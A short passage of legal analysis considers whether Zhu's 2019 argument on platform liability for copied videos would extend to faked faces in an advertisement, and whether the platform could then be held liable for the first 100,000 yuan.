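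Zhu's 2019 argument, which he made about copied videos, would matter most here. If it also applied to faked faces, the platform would have had to review the advertisement before the actor complained, and its ability to sort and target videos would be evidence that it could have done so. A court that agreed would be more likely to hold the platform liable for the first 100,000 yuan as well.
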